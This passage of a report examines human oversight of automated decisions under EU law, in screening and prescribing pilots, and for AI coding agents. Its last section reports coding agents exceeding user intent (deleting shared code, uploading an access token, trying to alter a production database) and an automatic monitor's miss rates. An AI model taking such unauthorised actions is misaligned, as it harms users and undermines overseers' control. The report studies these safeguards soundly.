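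Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. A benefits office could therefore run an old system without meeting Article 14 for more than three and a half years from now.

### Token review under the GDPR

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, people can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must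 contain suitable safeguards.

Having someone sign off whatever the computer produces does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated under Article 22. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, which Spain's AEPD quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatic profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

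Courts have taken a similar view. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic when the company closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score calculated by the German company Schufa can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though an employee of the lender formally decides. These rulings help people who can show that a review was only a formality, which is difficult for a claimant who sees only a letter with an official's name on it.

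### Ben Green's critique

Green (2021), a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that officials remain free to depart from an algorithm's recommendation. A third group requires human input to be "meaningful", for instance by requiring overseers to understand the algorithm and have the authority to overrule it.

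Green argued that all three kinds share two flaws. First, the policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong or unfair and correct it, which the evidence suggests they cannot do. Second, because lawmakers assume that people can do this, the policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency facing criticism of its software can reply that a human makes the final decision. Green's examples include a tool that Austria's employment service developed to score jobseekers' chances of finding work. It gave women lower scores, and officials defended it as merely a "second opinion" for caseworkers.

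The requirement also spreads responsibility, which makes it hard to assign. The vendor can say that its product only advises, and the agency can say that its staff make the decisions, so the caseworker ends up with the blame, much as Elish described for the operators of machines.

Green proposes replacing this with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public must then be able to review these justifications, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. If a trial shows that staff miss most of the algorithm's errors, the agency must change the proposed oversight or do without the algorithm.

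The proposal would be expensive for a small town, and the results of a trial with one caseload may not hold for another. It also requires algorithms to pass a test that human decision-makers have never had to pass. An agency that drops a mediocre algorithm may return to staff who make worse decisions. A fair trial would therefore need a third group, in which staff decide without the algorithm.

The nearest equivalent in the AI Act is Article 27. Before first using most high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. They do not have to prove that the measures work, and no elected body has to approve them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments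 on whether oversight is effective. If regulators required experiments as proof of compliance with Article 14, the Act would come close to Green's first stage, but if they accepted a checklist, his objection would still stand.

### Do reviewers correct the machine?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran one of the largest experiments on this question. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well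 or repaid more.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

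Yet this weak influence changed the outcome. Professionals deciding alone had slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. A supervisor looking at any single choice could not have detected the change, because it shows up only in the totals. This is a good reason to monitor results across many cases, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore calls for a shift from individual reviewers to oversight of the whole system.

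The experiment differed from real hiring in that the stakes were a few euros, nobody interviewed an applicant, and participants did not learn how their choices had turned out. Following either AI would also have earned most of them more, so the payment rewarded discrimination to some extent. Real employers may also reward it. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

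Other experiments also suggest that human oversight can fail in several ways besides blind obedience. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, comparing responses to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. They found no automation bias, even among the civil servants in the third experiment. In the second, however, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them warier.

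The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Whether people trust a machine too much or too little, they seem to have trouble telling its good advice from bad.

The best-known exception comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone there reports suspected child abuse or neglect, call workers decide whether to send an investigator, and an algorithm gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores in some cases. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they could not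 see the correct score and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation. Green acknowledges this case as evidence against his general finding.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later studied four years of decisions in the same county. They found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. Their effect on accuracy was less clear, partly because nobody knows what an investigator would have found in the cases the county did not investigate.

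Border screening is another exception. EU states compare air passengers' data with databases and risk criteria, and officers must review each match individually. In a 2022 judgment, the Court of Justice noted that in 2018 and 2019 this review had found the match to be wrong for at least five out of six people flagged. Without the review, many innocent travellers would have come under suspicion, though the figure does not measure how many dangerous passengers the officers cleared by mistake.

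These reviewers had advantages that the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lacked. The call workers had heard the caller's account, which the algorithm did not have, and the border officers expected most matches to be wrong. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to help where people were better at the task than the AI. A reviewer adds little when they see the same data as the machine and the machine is usually right.

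### The case for the duty

Defenders of the duty can accept most of this evidence, because catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone who loses a benefit may have an explanation that the form has no place for, and can give it to an official with the power to act on it. A court or an ombudsman can also question a named official about why the decision was reasonable. And somebody has to be able to switch the system off if a software update goes wrong. None of this requires the official to find every error in routine cases.

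Outside biometric identification, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system in any particular situation, but it does not require anyone to approve every output. The form of oversight may vary with the risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, takes the same view of automated decision-making (ADM). Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) calls for formal and robust procedures where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter ones where it is low.

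This is a good defence of having a person available, but not of counting that person as a safeguard against the algorithm's errors, which is what Green objects to. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price suggest a way to reconcile the two positions. They argue that policymakers should stop adding a human carelessly and should regulate the combined system of human and machine, including the human's workload and tools.

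### A clerk with five minutes per case

Suppose that a clerk in a benefits office must decide 80 claims in a working day of 400 minutes, or one every five minutes. An AI system recommends approving 64 and refusing 16, and two of the refusals are wrong. A proper check, which includes reading the documents and telephoning the claimant, takes 20 minutes. (The numbers are invented, but they are not extreme.)

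Checking everything properly would take

80 claims × 20 minutes = 1,600 minutes

which is the work of four clerks. If the clerk properly checks only the refusals, that takes 320 minutes. Suppose also that each override requires a written justification, which takes another 15 minutes. After correcting the two mistakes, the clerk has 50 minutes left for 64 approvals, or 47 seconds each. A clerk who instead accepts every recommendation meets the quota easily.

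Under these conditions Green is right. The clerk has been trained, understands the system and can overrule it, so the office appears to satisfy most of Article 14. Yet the two wrong refusals will usually go out. The EDPS has advised that overseers should be able to act "without fear of repercussions", according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025). A quota that makes no allowance for the time an override takes is a repercussion, even if no manager complains about overrides. A refused claimant might argue under Article 22 that the review was a token, but the clerk's high rate of agreement with the system would not prove it, since the system is right about most claims.

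The defenders reply that the office could use the same 400 minutes differently. It could pay the 64 recommended approvals without individual review, if national law allows, and have the clerk spend 20 minutes on each proposed refusal. The remaining 80 minutes would cover the two written justifications and a check of two randomly chosen approvals. Claimants would get a hearing before they lose money, and the office would not need more staff.

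The drawback is that most mistaken approvals would go through, and claimants might later have to repay money they have already spent. The random checks limit this risk. If the office has 50 clerks, they check about 2,000 approvals a month. If the error rate rose from 1 to 3 per cent, the number of errors they could find would rise from about 20 to about 60, and managers could then suspend the automatic payments.

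Green would still want evidence that the longer checks work. The office could test them before launch by hiding 200 invented claims, each with a wrong refusal, among the clerks' practice cases. Suppose the clerks catch 60 in the five-minute routine and 150 when they have 20 minutes. Each clerk would then let through 1.4 wrong refusals a day with the five-minute routine and 0.5 with the 20-minute one. For 50 clerks working 220 days a year, that is 15,400 wrong refusals a year compared with 5,500. Elected representatives could decide whether 5,500 is acceptable, ideally after seeing how many wrong refusals clerks make without AI.

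The new routine would also depend on the quota staying at 80 claims. If managers doubled it, the clerk would have 32 refusals to check in the same 320 minutes, or ten minutes each. The trial results would no longer apply, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires the office to repeat the trial.

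## Medicine: dividing decisions between doctors and AI

In hospitals, as in the benefits office, the volume of cases is a bigger problem than speed, and specialists are scarce. Hospitals too can reserve human attention for the doubtful cases, and Swedish hospitals have tested this on more than 100,000 women.

### Supervising an AI or working with it

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) compares two ways for people to control an AI system while it operates. In supervision, people fix the division of labour beforehand, plan the task, instruct the machine, monitor it and step in when it fails. In human–machine teaming, both sides contribute throughout, keep each other informed and exchange tasks as circumstances change. A doctor who signs off an AI's finished diagnosis is supervising it. The two are working as a team if the AI flags part of a scan that it cannot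 judge, and the doctor takes over that part and enters a symptom that changes the AI's analysis.

Tsamados and colleagues prefer teaming because they see four weaknesses in supervision. People who only monitor lose track of the situation, and their skills fade. A fixed division of labour fails when conditions change unexpectedly. Long periods of good performance lead people to trust the machine too much. Supervisors also tend to focus on the machine's performance and neglect whether its use is lawful and fair. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, make these weaknesses worse because their behaviour is hard to predict. A supervisor may not know what a malfunction would look like.

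Team members also need a shared picture of the task and of each other's abilities, and must tell each other about changes and doubts. They must keep to an announced action long enough for others to rely on it, and develop common habits through practice. With foundation models, the shared picture is the hardest of these to achieve, because people cannot reliably inspect how such a model represents its task.

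Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for teaming is thin. They cite a review of 76 studies, most of which used laboratory simulations and games, and they found few tests in real work. Most researchers in this area also aim to improve performance and pay little attention to control. Passing tasks back and forth between humans and AI may even make it harder to establish afterwards who decided what, which matters for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

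### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. This takes a great deal of specialists' time, and most of the images show nothing wrong. A Swedish trial known as MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system helped to decide how many radiologists were needed. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the steps:

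1. The AI gives each examination a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marks suspicious areas. Radiologists look at the images first without the marks and then with them.
4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. They can refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

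Among the first 80,000 women, 92 per cent of those in the AI group scored 1 to 9. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in that group and 83,231 in the other, which was almost the same size:

(83,231 − 46,345) ÷ 83,231 ≈ 44 per cent fewer readings

At 50 examinations an hour, Lång and colleagues estimated, this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the full results in January 2026.

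| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first row depends partly on the third, because a cancer that appears between screenings counts as one that screening did not find. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. With AI, the share found is therefore

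6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5 per cent

Screening found more cancers in the AI group, with no more false alarms and little more than half the reading work. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was about 11 women in groups of roughly 53,000 and could be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer such cancers to 18 per cent more. The AI procedure narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance for accepting it, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent.

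Some commentators overlooked this. A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) treated the 12 per cent reduction as an established benefit, but an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly described it as not statistically significant.

The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and nearly all the radiologists were experienced. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Some of the extra cancers may have been harmless. In the interim results, radiologists using AI found 60 cancers that had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, compared with 38 without AI, and some such cancers never cause illness. Still, the gain in detection does not seem limited to Sweden. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast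 screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women in which the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, although it did not assign women at random.

### What the radiologists still controlled

A radiologist read every examination, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. They were willing to disagree with the AI. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the alarm was obviously false, but in the interim results they recalled only 189 of the 490 women the AI had placed in that group. Of those 189, 136 had cancer.

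The researchers dropped the second reading for about nine women in ten. The AI's score determined which women these were, and no doctor reviewed the individual decisions. People controlled the process in advance by choosing the cut-off score and allowing only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone. As a safety limit, the researchers could have halted the trial if the detection rate in the AI group had been 3 cancers per 1,000 women or lower, compared with the usual 5, after 80,000 women had enrolled.

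Control in advance suits breast screening because the work is predictable. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) argues that people can control a military robot through prior instructions only if they can anticipate the situations it will encounter. A screening unit takes the same views of the breast with the same equipment every day, so its staff can anticipate most of what the AI will encounter.

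The Swedish procedure is shared control, but it is not teaming as Tsamados and colleagues define it, because the division of labour never changes. It still avoids one of the weaknesses they see in supervision, because the radiologists read images themselves instead of watching a machine do it, so they stay engaged and keep practising.

Lång and colleagues also deliberately used the AI's influence on people. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they saw a low score and to miss fewer cancers when they saw a high one. The danger is a cancer that the AI scores low, because only one radiologist sees it and the score may make that person less careful. Sánchez describes a small experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with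 it. The experimenters had deliberately included a much higher share of AI errors than occurs in practice. In the Swedish trial, the benefits evidently outweighed such cases, but this could change if radiologists come to trust the scores more.

### When the combination does worse

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Across 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, the average loss was 0.23 standard deviations, a small but clear difference. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, as in diagnosis. The combination tended to do better in tasks where people created something, such as a text.

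Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI did better than people without it. Both findings can hold at once. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor alone in 75. The doctor overrides the AI 15 times, correcting five of its errors but replacing ten of its right answers with wrong ones. Together they score

90 + 5 − 10 = 85

which is better than the doctor and worse than the AI. The combination beats both only if the doctor's overrides correct more errors than they introduce.

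The Swedish trial is compatible with the meta-analysis. It showed that radiologists with AI outperform two radiologists without it, but it had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's judgment.

The average from the meta-analysis may not apply directly to a hospital, because the experiments differed greatly in their tasks and results, and many were short and artificial. Most showed people the AI's answer and asked them for a decision. Very few divided the task between the person and the AI, so the meta-analysis is better evidence about people reviewing an AI's answers than about arrangements like the Swedish one.

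Goh and colleagues tested second-guessing in medicine in a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews. They gave 50 physicians six complex written cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 for those with only conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92. Today's models are much stronger, so the gap between AI alone and physicians using AI may now be wider. But written cases favour the model because they already contain the facts that a doctor has to get from a patient.

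Warning doctors about automation bias, the approach the EU's Article 14 relies on, may not prevent it. In another trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial included no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have reduced the bias, but it did not eliminate it.

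### Evidence of lost skill

Doctors can correct an AI only while they can still do the work themselves. Bainbridge predicted that automation would erode this ability, and a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provides some of the first direct evidence from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI can highlight suspected growths on the screen.

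Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had performed without AI. In the three months before their four centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, when they had become used to having AI but performed these procedures without it, they did so in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points).

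The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods. They adjusted for some differences between patients, and the fall remained. But three months is too short to show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were paying less attention, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts.

Even if the effect is real, hospitals might still benefit from using the AI. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, AI assistance raised adenoma detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. Taking the smaller gain and the Polish loss at face value, a hospital would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than 40 per cent of procedures:

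40% × 9 points gained = 60% × 6 points lost

The loss of skill would matter more during an outage or if the AI began to fail unnoticed, because the doctors would be less able to do its work or correct its errors. Hospitals could limit this risk by scheduling some procedures without AI and tracking each doctor's results in them.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review, each looser than the last as the number of patients grows.

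The state already had a similar programme for renewals, which the company Doctronic has run since January. The programme's rules are in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne (Nolla Health) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew a prescription that a clinician has already issued | Issue a first prescription |
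| Medicines | Nearly 200, excluding controlled substances | A short list of topical treatments |
| A physician approves each decision | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

It is unclear which programme is riskier. A renewal continues a treatment a clinician chose, whereas the acne AI has to decide what a new patient needs. But a mistake with an acne cream usually does less harm than one with a blood thinner or a heart drug, both of which are on the renewal list. The potential harm matters most after the first stage, when a patient may take the medicine before a physician reviews the decision.

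The renewal AI confirms the patient's identity, checks the prescription against pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. It refers complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also request one. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, considers such safeguards meaningful, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

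In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the letter strongly recommended suspending the renewal programme. A more specific objection, published in Drug Topics (2026), is that the AI cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. Better review of the AI's decisions would not fix this, because the reviewing physician doesn't have the measurement either.

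### What 100 cases without an error can show

Suppose a physician approves the first 100 acne prescriptions and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero, since a short run of cases may be lucky. If the AI makes errors at a rate *p*, the chance of 100 correct cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

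(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 per cent

An AI that makes three errors in every 100 prescriptions would pass this stage without an error about once in 20 attempts. If the AI makes no errors over 250 patients, the upper bound on its error rate falls to about 1.2 per cent, and if it makes none over 500, to about 0.6 per cent.

Even these figures assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician misses half of them, the upper bound after 100 clean cases is about 6 per cent. The figures also assume that later cases resemble the reviewed ones. In the renewal programme, the first 250 patients share a list of nearly 200 medicines, an average of little more than one patient per medicine. A clean record would be some evidence about common drugs but almost none about rarely prescribed ones. A clean record in the acne pilot would be more informative, because its 100 patients have the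 same condition and its list of medicines is short.

The weekly samples come next. Suppose that a physician checks 20 cases a week and that the AI makes one error in every 200 cases. The chance that a given week's sample includes at least one error is

1 − (199 ÷ 200)^20 ≈ 9.5 per cent

Reviewers would need 30 weeks of samples, more than half of the one-year pilot, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one error. If the AI wrote 200 prescriptions a week, about 30 patients would receive a wrong one in that time. Sampling works much better for detecting a sharp deterioration. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 5 per cent, one week's sample would have a 64 per cent chance of including an error, and two weeks' samples would have an 87 per cent chance.

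### When to tighten review again

Staged oversight should be able to move in both directions. Several events would justify returning to an earlier stage:

- **A serious error.** One prescription for a drug to which the patient had reported an allergy should be enough to restore prior approval until someone has found the cause.
- **Repeated smaller errors.** The state could set a threshold of two errors in 100 sampled cases, or five weeks of samples. An AI with an error rate of 5 per cent would reach it 96 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5 per cent only 9 per cent of the time.
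- **A change to the system.** New software, more medicines or a different group of patients should restart the count, because the old record no longer describes the system in use.
- **Warnings from outside the sample.** A rise in complaints or in queries from pharmacists should at least lead to a larger sample.

Someone also has to check results across many cases, because some failures are visible only there, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez reviews, found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

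Utah's renewal agreement provides for some of this. The company must report monthly how often physicians agree with the AI, and must report complaints and any harm it learns of. But the renewal sets no minimum rate of agreement, and no result automatically returns the programme to an earlier stage. The state can tighten review by demanding a plan to fix a problem or requiring further safeguards, and it can end the programme at any time. Unlike the Swedish researchers, who set a limit of 3 cancers per 1,000 women, it has not committed in advance to a point at which it will tighten review.

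The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) includes the acne pilot's review methods in the company's safety protocol, which can be amended only if all parties sign, including the company. The agreement also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's decisions cause, which gives it a financial reason to find errors early. But the company also has a reason to limit review, since subscriptions start at $4.99 a month and physicians' time is expensive.

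Returning to stricter review also requires physicians who are free to do it. If the AI's workload had grown to 2,000 prescriptions a week and each approval took three minutes, prior approval would take 100 hours of physicians' time a week. Without enough physicians, the company would face a backlog like Waymo's in San Francisco, and would have to make patients wait or stop accepting new ones. The renewal programme needs reserve physicians more than the acne pilot does, because most people can safely wait a few days for an acne cream, but someone who has run out of a heart drug may not be able to.

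## AI coding agents: approving commands one by one

In Utah, a physician approves an AI system's first prescriptions, and the review loosens later. Companies that sell AI coding agents started similarly, with a person approving each command before the agent ran it. But that person was usually a programmer in the middle of a project, who could get hundreds of requests a day.

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software for a user. It connects a language model to tools that can read and edit files, run commands and use the internet. Suppose a user asks the agent to find out why an online shop rejects some valid postcodes.

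1. The user states the goal. The agent's software adds context, such as the project's files and a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model drafts a plan. Some products show it to the user for approval.
3. The model issues a command, for instance to search the files, edit one of them, install a component or run a test.
4. The tool returns its output, such as an error message, and the model uses it to choose the next command. Steps 3 and 4 may repeat hundreds of times.
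5. The agent presents its result, usually as a list of changed lines that the user can accept or reject.

The user specifies only the first step in any detail, and leaves the agent to judge how to do the rest.

### Why companies asked for permission

A single command can delete a folder, publish private code or alter a live database. A check before the command runs can prevent the damage, and the user knows best what they wanted, so asking the user for approval seems natural. Anthropic originally built its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some of the mistakes the company had seen internally. Agents had deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster, and tried to change a production database. In each case the agent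 was pursuing the user's goal but went further than the user intended.

If a coding agent asks a programmer to approve 200 commands a day and each takes one minute to check properly, the checks take 3 hours and 20 minutes, much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Most people don't spend that long and instead stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. The users' settings are better evidence of whether they checked each command. About 62 per cent had at some point switched the requests off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), and a quarter of interactive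 sessions started with the requests switched off. Approving each command had become a formality for some users, and others had stopped doing it, as the four-step argument against constant control predicts.

Competition also discourages manual approval. Among Anthropic's business customers, those who let software approve commands completed about 25 per cent more code changes than those who did not. A manager who sees that figure has a reason to drop manual approval, although more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt the feature.

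### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic wanted to replace the person with an automatic check, a second AI model that reads the user's messages and the command the agent is about to run. This model does not receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot affect its decision. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. If the check blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve commands again.

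To compare human approval with the automatic check, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automatic check.

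The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the check blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check had allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the check both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
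| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, raising the share from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The other 110 would still have gone through. Stopping the extra six would have required all 1,053 people to review every request in their sessions.

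The human reviewer adds even less than the separate success rates suggest, because testers were worse at spotting the commands that the check missed, where review was most needed. They caught 6 of these 116 commands, but would have caught about 16 if they had matched their 13.6 per cent success rate on the others. The commands that the software missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

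Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more requests blocked it only about 5 per cent of the time. The check performed equally well throughout.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was justifying a product change when it published the study on 7 August 2026. A week later, it began making the automatic check the default. By mid-November, interactive sessions on every plan started with the check turned on, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic also chose the study's dangerous commands and designed the software it compared with people.

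The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who might lose a month of work would presumably read the requests more carefully. On the other hand, the testers had to answer the requests, which real users had often switched off.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Testers who had got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report whether the researchers placed the command at random points, which would have reduced this problem.

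The software's 89 per cent figure applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, the check missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of these misses, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a set of changes may not have agreed to erase the history of those changes.

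An outside test had much worse results. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the automatic checks in three products missed between 67 and 92 per cent of actions the user had not authorised. When the researchers added an explicit statement of what the user had authorised, the checks missed only 8 to 26 per cent. The samples were small (Claude Code's check was tested on 24 unauthorised actions), but the improvement was large. This suggests that people can make the checks more reliable by stating the limits before the agent starts.

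Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. These figures rely on an AI model's grading of the harm, and users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

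These weaknesses would have to explain a very large gap, since the testers would have had to do six and a half times as well to match the software. The study is therefore good evidence that approving commands one by one is a poor safeguard against obvious dangers. It is much weaker evidence that software can judge subtle cases, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

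### Reviewing a plan instead of a command

Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people review plans more carefully.

It may be, but a plan also gives people more to object to. Suppose that a plan covers 16 steps and that a user has the same 3 per cent chance of objecting to each. The chance of at least one objection is

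1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39 per cent

so users could reject plans this often without examining any step more carefully. Many of those rejections probably express a preference for another approach and have nothing to do with danger. Even on this sceptical reading, though, the user raises the same objections by answering one request instead of 16, and raises them before the work begins.

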